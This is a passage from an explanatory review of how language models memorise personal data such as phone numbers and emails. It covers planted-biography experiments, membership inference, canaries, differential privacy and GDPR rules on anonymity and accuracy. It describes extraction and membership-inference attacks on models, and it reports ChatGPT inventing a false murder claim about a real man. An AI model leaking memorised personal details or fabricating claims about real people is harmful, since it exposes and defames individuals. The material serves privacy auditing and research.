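- **Unseen details that are really unseen.** A new web page can list an old phone number, so testers must search the whole training set for each detail. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* describes a similar problem with a set of supposedly unseen emails. Many contained news articles that were probably in the training data, so the researchers removed them.
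- **Three prompts for each detail.** These would be the original text, a rewording that keeps every name and number in the same place, and a mismatched text.
- **The same measure of success.** Scoring each detail by its exact probability would remove the difference between one greedy attempt and 32 samples.
- **Separate results** for code and prose, for email addresses and phone numbers, and for each level of overlap.

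If Pythia is mostly guessing, it should do about as well on unseen details as on training details with the same overlap. Memorisation should instead give it a clear advantage on the training details, even at low overlap, and most of that advantage should disappear when testers reword the prompt.

Subtraction would still miss an address that a model has memorised but could also have guessed. To find such an address, researchers would have to retrain the model without the record and see whether it still produced the address. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) points out that this requires several extra models for every sequence tested, which is impractical for large commercial models. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter standard that counts a string as memorised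 only if the model recalls it better than it could from context alone.

The comparison can also support a claim about one person. Cooper and colleagues score a text by the probability that the model gives it, and compare the score with those of N similar unseen texts:

p-value = (1 + number of unseen texts with at least as high a score) / (N + 1)

Suppose testers compare Ines's phone number with 999 unseen numbers in similar prompts, and four of the unseen numbers score at least as high as hers. The p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, which is good evidence that the model memorised her number. A high p-value would not show that it hadn't, because a different prompt might still lead the model to produce the number.

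## What makes personal data more likely to be memorised?

A model is more likely to memorise a personal detail that appears many times in its training data, makes up a larger share of that data, or appears late in training. Larger models also memorise more. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers planted biographies of invented people in the training data.

### Planting text at random

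Studies of existing models can show that models reproduce repeated text more often, but not that repetition is the cause. Text that many websites copy also tends to be simple or formulaic, and a model might reproduce it for that reason. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned the number of copies of each text they planted in the training data. Apart from chance, the groups of texts differed only in how often they appeared, so repetition must explain any systematic difference in memorisation.

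Wei and colleagues trained eight core models, one for each combination of size (1 or 8 billion parameters), amount of training text (100 or 500 billion tokens) and whether the training text included planted text. The planted text included book passages, test questions and the biographies. Each biography followed a template and had nine attributes, including a name, birthplace, date of birth, email address, occupation and long random ID. Each biography appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

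The planted text made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one. Wei and colleagues also removed 7,540 ordinary documents that matched planted text, to keep the copy counts accurate. The biographies with zero copies provide the unseen details that many studies of memorisation lack.

### Repetition and model size

The table shows how well a biography's probability distinguished planted biographies from unseen ones. The figures are AUROCs for the models trained on 500 billion tokens.

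| Copies in training data | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy of a biography was almost undetectable with this test, while 64 copies made it easy to recognise. The larger model needed only 16 copies to nearly match the smaller model's result with 64. This is consistent with *Leak It*, which found that leaks increased with model size. As a check, Wei and colleagues ran the same test on an 8-billion-parameter model trained without the planted text. Its AUROCs were between 0.49 and 0.52, as expected if the groups differed only by chance.

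These scores don't show how easily someone could extract a detail. When the training data included 16 copies of a biography and the prompt contained most of it, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens got the missing detail right almost every time. It did much worse when the prompt contained only the person's name.

### Diluting the data and placing it early

Wei and colleagues planted the same text in two training sets, one five times as large as the other. When the number of copies was the same, the models trained on the larger set memorised less on nearly every test. They therefore recommend diluting sensitive data by training on more text.

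Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens is the same share as 2,400 copies in the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3. If memorisation depended only on that share, a commercial model would memorise few private people's details. But results from two training sets can't establish that rule for Llama 3's, which is 30 times as large as the bigger of them. Many commercial models also have far more than 8 billion parameters, which should increase memorisation.

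Dilution also works only if the extra text doesn't contain the same details. Wei and colleagues kept the number of copies fixed, but a developer who collects five times as many web pages will probably also collect more copies of Ines Halvorsen's phone number.

To test timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more models, each with 1 billion parameters, and planted the text during only one half or one quarter of training. The finished model showed no memorisation of the text when it appeared only in the first quarter, but when it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than one trained on the same text throughout. Copies saved during training showed that memorisation peaked when the planted text ended and then declined. Their second recommendation is therefore to place sensitive data early in training.

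A developer can follow that advice only after finding the sensitive data, and by then removing it would usually be safer. Details that recur across the web are also hard to confine to the start of training. In the Pythia models, where nobody had ordered the data this way, Subramani and colleagues found that the largest model reproduced personal details at about the same rate from halfway through training to the end.

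### Some details are easier to extract than others

Email addresses were unusually easy to extract. The models could often generate them from a person's name and nationality alone. When choosing among 15 similar addresses, the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens picked the right one 86% of the time for highly repeated biographies, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

The models could reproduce the random ID when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but not when it contained only the name. Occupations were harder to identify than other details. With only the name and nationality in the prompt, the models chose the right occupation less than half the time, even for highly repeated biographies.

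Most details were harder to extract the later they appeared in the biography, although email addresses and IDs were exceptions. Because every biography followed the same order, the experiment can't fully separate the effects of a detail's type and its position. The biographies contained no phone numbers, but the random ID is probably the closest substitute, since neither can be worked out from a name.

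### Why fine-tuning is different

Repetition predicted memorisation less well in a study of fine-tuning, *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026). Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 26,306 German hospital reports. The model learned to write follow-up plans, so people's names appeared in its training inputs but not in its target outputs.

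Szep and colleagues gave the model the text before each name, plus the name's first letter, and counted every output that matched any name in the reports. A name's frequency in the reports explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it (a correlation of about 0.49).

Many of these matches were probably guesses. The model produced 9,638 before fine-tuning and 11,754 after, and the average over repeated fine-tuning runs was 9,835. When Szep and colleagues counted only the right name for each prompt, the total rose from 25 to 91. The weak link with frequency may therefore partly reflect which names are easy to guess.

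Guessing may also explain some of the differences between languages. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages. The model produced a higher share of the names in English and Spanish than in German, Italian and Swedish, typically by 2 to 4 percentage points. But across all seven languages it produced 3,402 correct names before fine-tuning and 3,601 after, so most of the correct names did not depend on the fine-tuning data.

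During fine-tuning, developers often train the model to predict only the response, rather than every token as in pretraining, so it never has to predict a name that appears only in the input.

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested how the input affects memorisation. They trained models to rewrite emails and ended each rewritten email with a four-digit code, which served as a canary (a made-up string planted in training data). When the original email also contained the code, the models learned to copy it and could not recall it once it was removed, even after extensive repetition in training. When the original email did not show the code, the models had to memorise it to produce it correctly, and they sometimes did so after very few repetitions.

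*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with invented job applicants. Each applicant had a portal number calculated from other details in the application. When the rule was simple, the models learned it and memorised almost nothing. When it was too hard to learn, they memorised which number belonged to which person. Memorisation therefore seems most likely when a model has to predict a detail that it can't copy or work out, such as Ines's phone number in a document that mentions it once.

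When the model does have to predict such details, fine-tuning can be riskier than pretraining. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026), a study of models that forecast numerical data, notes that each record in a small dataset makes up a larger share of the training, the model usually processes each record several times, and no later training can overwrite it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that memorisation kept rising long after the models had stopped improving on unseen examples. Stopping training earlier prevented much of this memorisation, but helped least with rare, unpredictable details.

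Other training records can also affect whether memorisation of a record is detectable. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that canaries repeated twice were detectable when other canaries appeared up to 64 times, but not when every canary appeared twice. Wei and colleagues found little interference between books, personal data and test questions in pretraining, but they compared categories rather than individual records.

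The training method also affects memorisation. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* compares an ordinary language model with a diffusion model. Both have 1.1 billion parameters and the same training data, including one pass through the Enron emails. For 213 of 3,000 email addresses, the ordinary model had at least a 50% chance of producing the address within 10,000 attempts. The diffusion model reached that threshold for only 16. The test may understate the diffusion model's memorisation, because prompting with the preceding text suits a model that learned to predict text from left to right.

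### Asking in a different language

Nazare and colleagues found that a prompt translated into another language can leak an English record. They searched the web for 200 translations per type of detail and found no exact matches, so the translations were probably not in the models' training data.

The table shows the number of correct details with French prompts as a percentage of the number with the original English ones.

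| Model | Twitter handles | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90% | 59% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81% | 64% | 19% |
| GPT-J 6B | 42% | 17% | 4% |

When prompts changed from English to French, Llama and Qwen, which were trained on several languages, still produced a far larger share of the correct email addresses than GPT-J, which was trained mainly on English. GPT-J produced 726 correct addresses with English prompts and 121 with French ones, while Qwen produced 328 and 210. Testing only in English would therefore be misleading about which model leaks more to French speakers.

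Llama and Qwen did better with a faithful translation than with an English paraphrase that kept the names, which suggests that the order and format of the original text matter more than its language.

Qwen2.5 7B gave 10 correct phone numbers when prompted in German and 54 when prompted in French, mainly because it was less likely to give any phone number in German. It gave one for 468 of the 3,000 German prompts, compared with 2,443 of the French ones. In each language, about 2% of those numbers were correct.

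### Does learning rare facts require memorisation?

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that an accurate model may have to memorise examples that appear only once. Suppose a program learns to recognise birds from photographs, and one species appears in a single photograph. The species might be uncommon but likely to appear again, in which case memorising its label will help, or so rare that the program will never need it. One photograph isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the program has to memorise the very rare species too if it is to get the uncommon ones right.

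Feldman defines how far a program has memorised the label of an example as:

memorisation = P(right label after training with the example) − P(right label after training without it)

If a program labels an example correctly 95% of the time after training with it and 10% of the time after training without it, the example's memorisation score is 0.85.

Feldman then calculates how much a program's error rate rises if it doesn't memorise. In one case, there are 50,000 training examples and 50,000 possible items, and each item's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. Each of these that the program fails to learn adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its error rate, so missing them all would add about 8 percentage points. Feldman gives about 7, probably because a program guessing among ten classes would sometimes be right. The best possible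 error rate in this case is about 15%.

Researchers have since found support for the theory in image recognition and language tasks, but the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how well the theory applies to more typical datasets. The theory also concerns labels, and the case for memorising phone numbers is weaker. A photograph of a rare bird helps a program recognise others of that species, but Ines's number doesn't help a model predict anyone else's. A developer can also recognise a phone number by its format and remove it, which Feldman's learning program cannot do.

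The Hubble results suggest that models often memorise less than would be ideal under Feldman's theory, since one copy of a biography left almost no detectable trace. This fits the finding that models often get a fact wrong when it appears only once in their training data. But one copy can be enough for some facts. When Wei and colleagues planted quiz questions with their answers, a single copy raised accuracy in the models trained on 100 billion tokens. The test used the same question format as the planted text, so the models might not learn a fact as easily from an ordinary web page.

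### The cost of preventing memorisation

Deduplication should greatly reduce the memorisation of details that appear dozens of times in the training data. It can't remove a detail that appears once, and it may miss one that appears in many different wordings. Wei and colleagues trained models on biographies that were either reworded or copied exactly. At high repetition, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on reworded biographies identified details from a person's name alone more accurately than the one trained on exact copies. This result also suggests that deduplication need not destroy a model's knowledge of well-known facts, because different documents would still state them, though Wei and colleagues did not measure that effect directly.

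Differential privacy limits how much each record can affect a model, including records that appear only once. Apart from a very small allowance, one record can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. Suppose Ines's birthday is in one record, and a model trained without it would guess the date correctly 1 time in 365. If ε is 1, training on the record can raise that probability to at most about 0.7%. If ε is 6, the multiplier is about 400, so the guarantee sets no useful limit.

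Even that weaker setting reduced leaks in practice. Szep and colleagues found that an ε of 6 cut the average number of correct names extracted from the hospital model from 46 to 27. The quality of the model's follow-up plans barely changed, but performance fell more on other tasks. Accuracy at classifying financial documents dropped from 87% to 75%, and the F1 score for extracting information from 2,553 pathology reports dropped from 0.86 to 0.55.

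Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found that differential privacy removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Their alternative trains two models on different halves of the data and penalises one when it gives a token a much higher probability than the other does. This brought memorisation close to the level of a model that had not been fine-tuned, with little loss of performance. But the penalty would apply to any fact that appears in only one half, whether it is a patient's identifier or a useful historical fact.

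These experiments measured performance on particular tasks, not how many facts a model could still recall. Feldman's theory predicts that models would mainly lose rare facts, a loss that can easily go unnoticed in an average score. To measure it, researchers would need to train models with and without each protection and compare their accuracy on facts that appear once, a few times and often in the training data.

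## What would show that a model does not hold a person's data?

A model may have stored Ines Halvorsen's phone number even if it fails to reproduce it, because another prompt or more samples might bring the number out, as an unusual prompt did with ChatGPT's training text. If the model does reproduce the number, it has stored it, provided that it couldn't have guessed the number or copied it from the prompt.

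To show that a model doesn't hold Ines's number, a developer therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on finding the right prompt. Membership inference uses the model's probabilities to estimate whether a text was in the training data. Canaries are made-up secrets planted in the training data to measure how well the model memorises them. Differential privacy limits how much the model can learn from any one record.

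### Membership inference

The simplest membership test uses the model's loss on a text, which is the average negative logarithm of its token probabilities:

loss = −(1/n) Σ ln p(token | preceding text)

The loss on Ines's number is 0.51, using the probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 from the first section. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so the test labels a text as training data if its loss is below a threshold. But a common phrase has a low loss whether or not it was in the training data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) describes versions that adjust for this. One subtracts a second model's loss on the same text, and another divides the loss by the text's size after compression.

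*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that averages such as AUROC are a poor guide to privacy. It recommends reporting the share of training records that a test finds (the true-positive rate) when it wrongly flags very few other records (a low false-positive rate). Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of 100 patients with a rare disease, and someone tests the records of 10,000 people, including those patients. If the test flags 40% of the patients and 5% of everyone else, it produces 40 correct flags and 495 false ones. With a stricter threshold, it might flag 4% of the patients and 0.01% of everyone else, which gives four correct flags and about one false one. The stricter test misses 96 of the patients, but it is the bigger threat to the four it finds because most of its flags are correct.

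A test can also have reasonable average accuracy but fail on the cases where its result seems most certain. On one image classifier, Carlini and colleagues found that the loss test was right 60% of the time. Only 48% of the images with the lowest 1% of losses were members of the training set. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, so the test was better at ruling images out than at finding members. That would help show that a model had not trained on Ines's page, but it may not carry over to language models, because they usually process most texts only about once and can still have a high loss on them afterwards.

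### Classifiers that never query the model

Duan and colleagues tried five membership tests on Pythia models, using training texts and held-out texts from the Pile. The best AUROC on computer code was about 0.72. On all other text, every AUROC was below 0.6. One reason is that training made only about one pass over a very large dataset. Another is that the held-out texts weren't entirely new. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data. An unseen page about Ines could likewise contain a line that appeared elsewhere in the training data.

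The tests were also sensitive to wording. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in training texts, the tests classified the altered texts as unseen with high confidence. An altered record could still contain the same private fact, so a "non-member" result is weak evidence that the model did not learn that fact.

Some earlier studies reported much higher scores, often because the two sets of texts differed in date or wording. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight published datasets. On each, a simple classifier that never queried a model beat the best reported membership test.

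The clearest case was WikiMIA, which uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best membership test found 43.2% of the members. Checking whether a text mentioned any date from 2023 onwards found 52.3%, and a classifier based on word counts found 94.7%. Even a one-month gap left differences in wording. Scientific papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a term linked to a conference deadline that month.

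A membership score is evidence about a model only if it beats that of a classifier that doesn't use the model. Maricato's sampling-based tests did not beat such a classifier. The near-chance scores that Luo and colleagues reported for mGPT are typical of tests on well-matched texts.

### Stronger tests in 2025 and 2026

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in the 2021 paper, is more powerful but far more expensive. The tester trains many reference models, some with the text in question and some without it, and compares their losses with that of the model under test:

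ratio = P(loss | trained with the text) / P(loss | trained without it)

Suppose the reference models trained with Ines's page have an average loss of 2.0 on it, and those trained without it have an average of 2.4. Losses in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the model under test has a loss of 2.1, that loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the page was in its training data as if it was not, which is only weak evidence that the page was there.

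Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to run LiRA on models with up to 1 billion parameters. The attack's AUROC stayed below 0.7 for models of every size trained for one pass over a typical amount of data. It rose to 0.80 for a 140-million-parameter model trained for ten passes over its data.

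The same study shows that a training text can be detected even when it is hard to extract. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were in the training data. But even the most extractable of those 713 would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A positive membership test on Ines's page would therefore not show that anyone could get her number out of the model.

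LiRA is also unreliable for individual records. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the records LiRA flagged at the strictest thresholds varied between runs. LiRA's precision also fell well below earlier near-perfect figures when members were rare and the model did not overfit its training data.

Two benchmarks from 2026 used matched texts to compare tests that need less computation. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared texts that Pythia models had already processed partway through training with texts still to come. The developers had shuffled the texts, so the two sets differed only by chance. Six tests on five sizes of model had AUROCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly better than guessing.

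In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched texts by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. They ran 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One of the simplest tests, based on file compression, had the best average AUROC, at 0.68. The more effective tests averaged 0.86 on purpose-built sets of mathematics problems and 0.59 on everything else. When Shi and colleagues replaced the matched training texts with randomly chosen ones, AUROCs changed by up to 0.42, which shows how easily a poor comparison can distort a result. Two of the text sources had already been filtered for personal information, so the benchmark provides little direct evidence about phone numbers.

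Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works better when it combines the scores of many paragraphs and documents. If the average scores of members and non-members differed by a fifth of a standard deviation, a test on one paragraph would have an AUROC of about 0.56, but a test that averaged 100 independent paragraphs would reach 0.92. A newspaper with thousands of articles might get a clear answer this way, but Ines, with one web page, probably wouldn't.

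A negative test result for one page is almost no evidence that the page was absent from the training data. Suppose a test flags 7% of texts that were in the training data and 5% of texts that weren't. If Ines's page had a 50% chance of being in the data before the test, a negative result lowers that chance only to 49.5%. Her number could also have entered the training data from another page.

### Canaries and exposure

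A developer can avoid the problem of matching texts by planting made-up secrets at random, as the planted biographies in the previous section did. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, proposed a measure called exposure for such canaries. The tester lists every string that could have been the secret, ranks them by the probability the model gives them, and finds the rank of the real one:

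exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the canary)

Suppose the canary is a six-digit code, so there are 1,000,000 possible strings. If the model ranks the real code first, the code's exposure is 19.9 bits, the maximum. If it ranks the code 1,000th, the exposure is 10 bits. A model that learned nothing about the code would be equally likely to give it any rank, so the chance of an exposure of at least 10 bits would be about 1 in 1,000. Exposures from canaries of different lengths aren't directly comparable, because the maximum depends on the number of possible strings. For a four-digit code, the maximum is 13.3 bits.

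Exposure can reveal memorisation that an extraction test would miss. The 2018 study planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in the training data of a small model. The model ranked this number first out of a billion and gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up. But the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding from that prompt would have produced a different number.

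Carlini and colleagues also used canaries to test Smart Compose, a Google product that suggests ways to finish sentences in emails. They planted random phrases among about a billion training sequences, repeating each phrase between 1 and 10,000 times. A phrase that appeared once had negligible exposure. One that appeared 10,000 times had about 10 bits of exposure, which was too little for their methods to extract it.

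Low exposure for canaries doesn't guarantee low exposure for real records. Carlini and colleagues recommend very unusual canaries to estimate the worst case and ordinary-looking ones to estimate the average. But according to *The Canary's Echo* (2025), models memorise unusual canaries more readily yet rarely reproduce them in normal use, so these canaries are a poor test of whether a model's everyday output leaks data.

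Memorisation also depends on when a canary appears in training. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, canaries that appeared a few times very late in training could show more memorisation than ones that appeared far more often but earlier. They warn that low risk under one test design is not enough evidence of low risk under another. A developer who plants ten copies of a code early in training learns little about whether the model memorised a phone number that appears twice near the end. Outsiders can't use canaries on a finished model, because somebody has to plant them before training.

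### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy covers every record, including ones that no test has tried to extract. Let M be the training method, D a set of training data, and D′ the same set with one record added or removed. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

This is the e^ε limit from the previous section, with δ as the small allowance. An outcome can be any result of using the finished model, such as the model outputting a birthday.

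To achieve this, developers calculate how each example would change the model's internal numbers at each training step and shrink any change above a fixed size. They then add random noise to the total, so that no single example has a clear effect. The noise also makes the model less accurate.

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters trained from scratch in this way. Google reported an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the earlier example of Ines's birthday, an ε of 2 would cap the model's chance of giving the right date at about 2% (7.4/365). Google also gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from training documents, checked whether it produced the next 50, and found no detectable memorisation. A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so that test alone would reveal little about whether the model had memorised one, but the mathematical guarantee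 applies to text of any length. Training this way substantially reduced the model's usefulness, which Google described as about that of ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

### What an audit can check

An auditor can test such a guarantee with membership inference on canaries. If a training method is differentially private, every membership test must satisfy:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

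With an ε of 2 and a false-positive rate of 1%, no test should find more than about 7.4% of the planted canaries. If an auditor finds 10%, and chance can't explain it, then ε must be at least ln(10), or about 2.3, so the claimed guarantee is false, probably because of a mistake in the code or the proof. Finding only 3% wouldn't prove the guarantee, because a better test might still refute it. Confidence that it holds has to come from the proof and from checking that the code follows it.

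The strength of an audit depends on its canaries. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) generated canaries with a language model at a high temperature, which made the text unusual but still readable. They fine-tuned a Gemma model on the Enron emails with 3,000 of these canaries mixed in, and held out another 3,000 for comparison. They were easier to detect than earlier kinds of canary, so they give a stricter test. Random strings of tokens can be too strange for a lightly fine-tuned model to learn, so an audit that uses them can underestimate the risk.

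Mitchell and colleagues also audited text generated by a fine-tuned model, since companies sometimes release such text instead of private data. They trained a second model on the generated text and checked whether it gave higher probabilities to the planted canaries than to the others. This test detected leaks more reliably than an earlier one based on how often pairs of tokens appear together in the generated text. They explain that a canary can slightly shift the wording of the whole dataset without appearing in any one passage.

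### One person's data in many records

The guarantee depends on what counts as one record, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly two pages of text. If Ines's phone number is in k sequences, the multiplier grows from e^ε to e^(kε), and δ grows too. With an ε of 2 and five sequences, the multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is too large to set a useful limit. Google acknowledges that VaultGemma can generally provide facts that appear in many sequences.

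A developer could instead protect all of a person's data as a single record. This is feasible when the data comes from user accounts, as it did for Smart Compose. Carlini and colleagues describe limiting how much that model learned from any small group of users. But on the web, Ines's details may appear on her employer's page, in a club's newsletter and in someone else's forum post. To treat these as one record, the developer would have to find every page about her and distinguish her from other people with the same name.

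### When does a model count as anonymous?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous information. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, said in Opinion 28/2024 that authorities can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must assess each case.

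A model counts as anonymous only if the probability of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model and the probability of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB expects documentary evidence, including how the developer chose and filtered the data and how well the model resisted known attacks such as membership inference and extraction. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, followed in July 2025 with guidance on how developers should analyse and document whether a model is anonymous.

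The EDPB gives no numerical threshold for "insignificant", and there is no obvious one in the measurements. Suppose a tester prompts a model for the phone numbers of 1,000 randomly chosen people in its training data and gets none. The 95% Wilson interval for the extraction rate still extends to 0.38%. If the training data contains the phone numbers of 10 million people, up to 38,000 of those numbers could be extractable with the same prompts.

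| Legal question | Closest measurement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone extract training data from the model? | Extraction with the preceding text and many samples | Untried prompts, and people outside the sample |
| Can ordinary queries reveal it? | Prompts with a name, and generic requests | Whether a correct answer was a guess |
| What means are reasonably likely? | Number of attempts and cost per detail | How much effort a court would consider likely |
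| Did training limit what the model stored? | Differential privacy, with an audit | Details that appear in several records |

A developer's best evidence would probably combine filtering out personal details before training, removing duplicates, training with differential privacy at a small ε, and running extraction tests on details known to be in the training data. Membership inference deserves less weight than its inclusion in the EDPB's list of attacks might suggest, because a test that barely beats guessing can make almost any large model look safe.

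### The argument that models are not databases

Some lawyers argue that models do not hold personal data. *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a paper from the US think tank ICLE, argues that a model's internal numbers encode probabilities rather than records. It also says that memorisation is rare and that privacy harm arises when a model discloses something. Hamburg's data protection authority took a similar view of storage in July 2024. A few months later, the EDPB declined to adopt that view as a general rule.

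ICLE's description of how models work is right, but it doesn't show whether a particular detail can be recovered. The planted number in the 2018 experiment wasn't in a table either, and the model still ranked it first out of a billion. ICLE also understates how often memorisation occurs. It describes the GPT-2 study as finding 604 memorised passages in 600,000 outputs, a rate of about 0.1%, but the researchers checked only 1,800 of those outputs, so nobody knows how many of the others were memorised.

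ICLE's stronger argument is that US liability usually depends on disclosing or misusing information, so tests of a model's output matter more than tests of what it has stored. But ICLE discusses only US law, and the EDPB's test depends on what someone could obtain from a model, even if nobody has done so yet.

### False statements about real people

The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT what it knew about him and received an invented story that he had murdered his children. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. In an earlier complaint in Austria, noyb said that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birthday for a public figure, and that OpenAI had said it could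 block the information but not correct it.

ICLE correctly argues that an invented claim is not evidence that a model has memorised anything. But false information can still relate to a person, since otherwise the duty to correct inaccurate data would make little sense. A model could therefore pass every memorisation test and still break the accuracy rule. Deleting Ines's records from the training data might make a breach more likely, if the model then guessed instead of declining to answer.

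Li and colleagues report that Sweden's data protection authority recommends measures such as giving the model source documents, setting confidence thresholds and having people review answers. They object that regulators rely too heavily on accuracy, because a model that is usually right encourages people to trust it when it is wrong. A hallucination rate is also an average over many questions, while the GDPR gives rights to individuals. A rate of 1% would not help the man in Norway, and a regulator judging his complaint would need to see the model's answers about him across many samples and differently worded questions.
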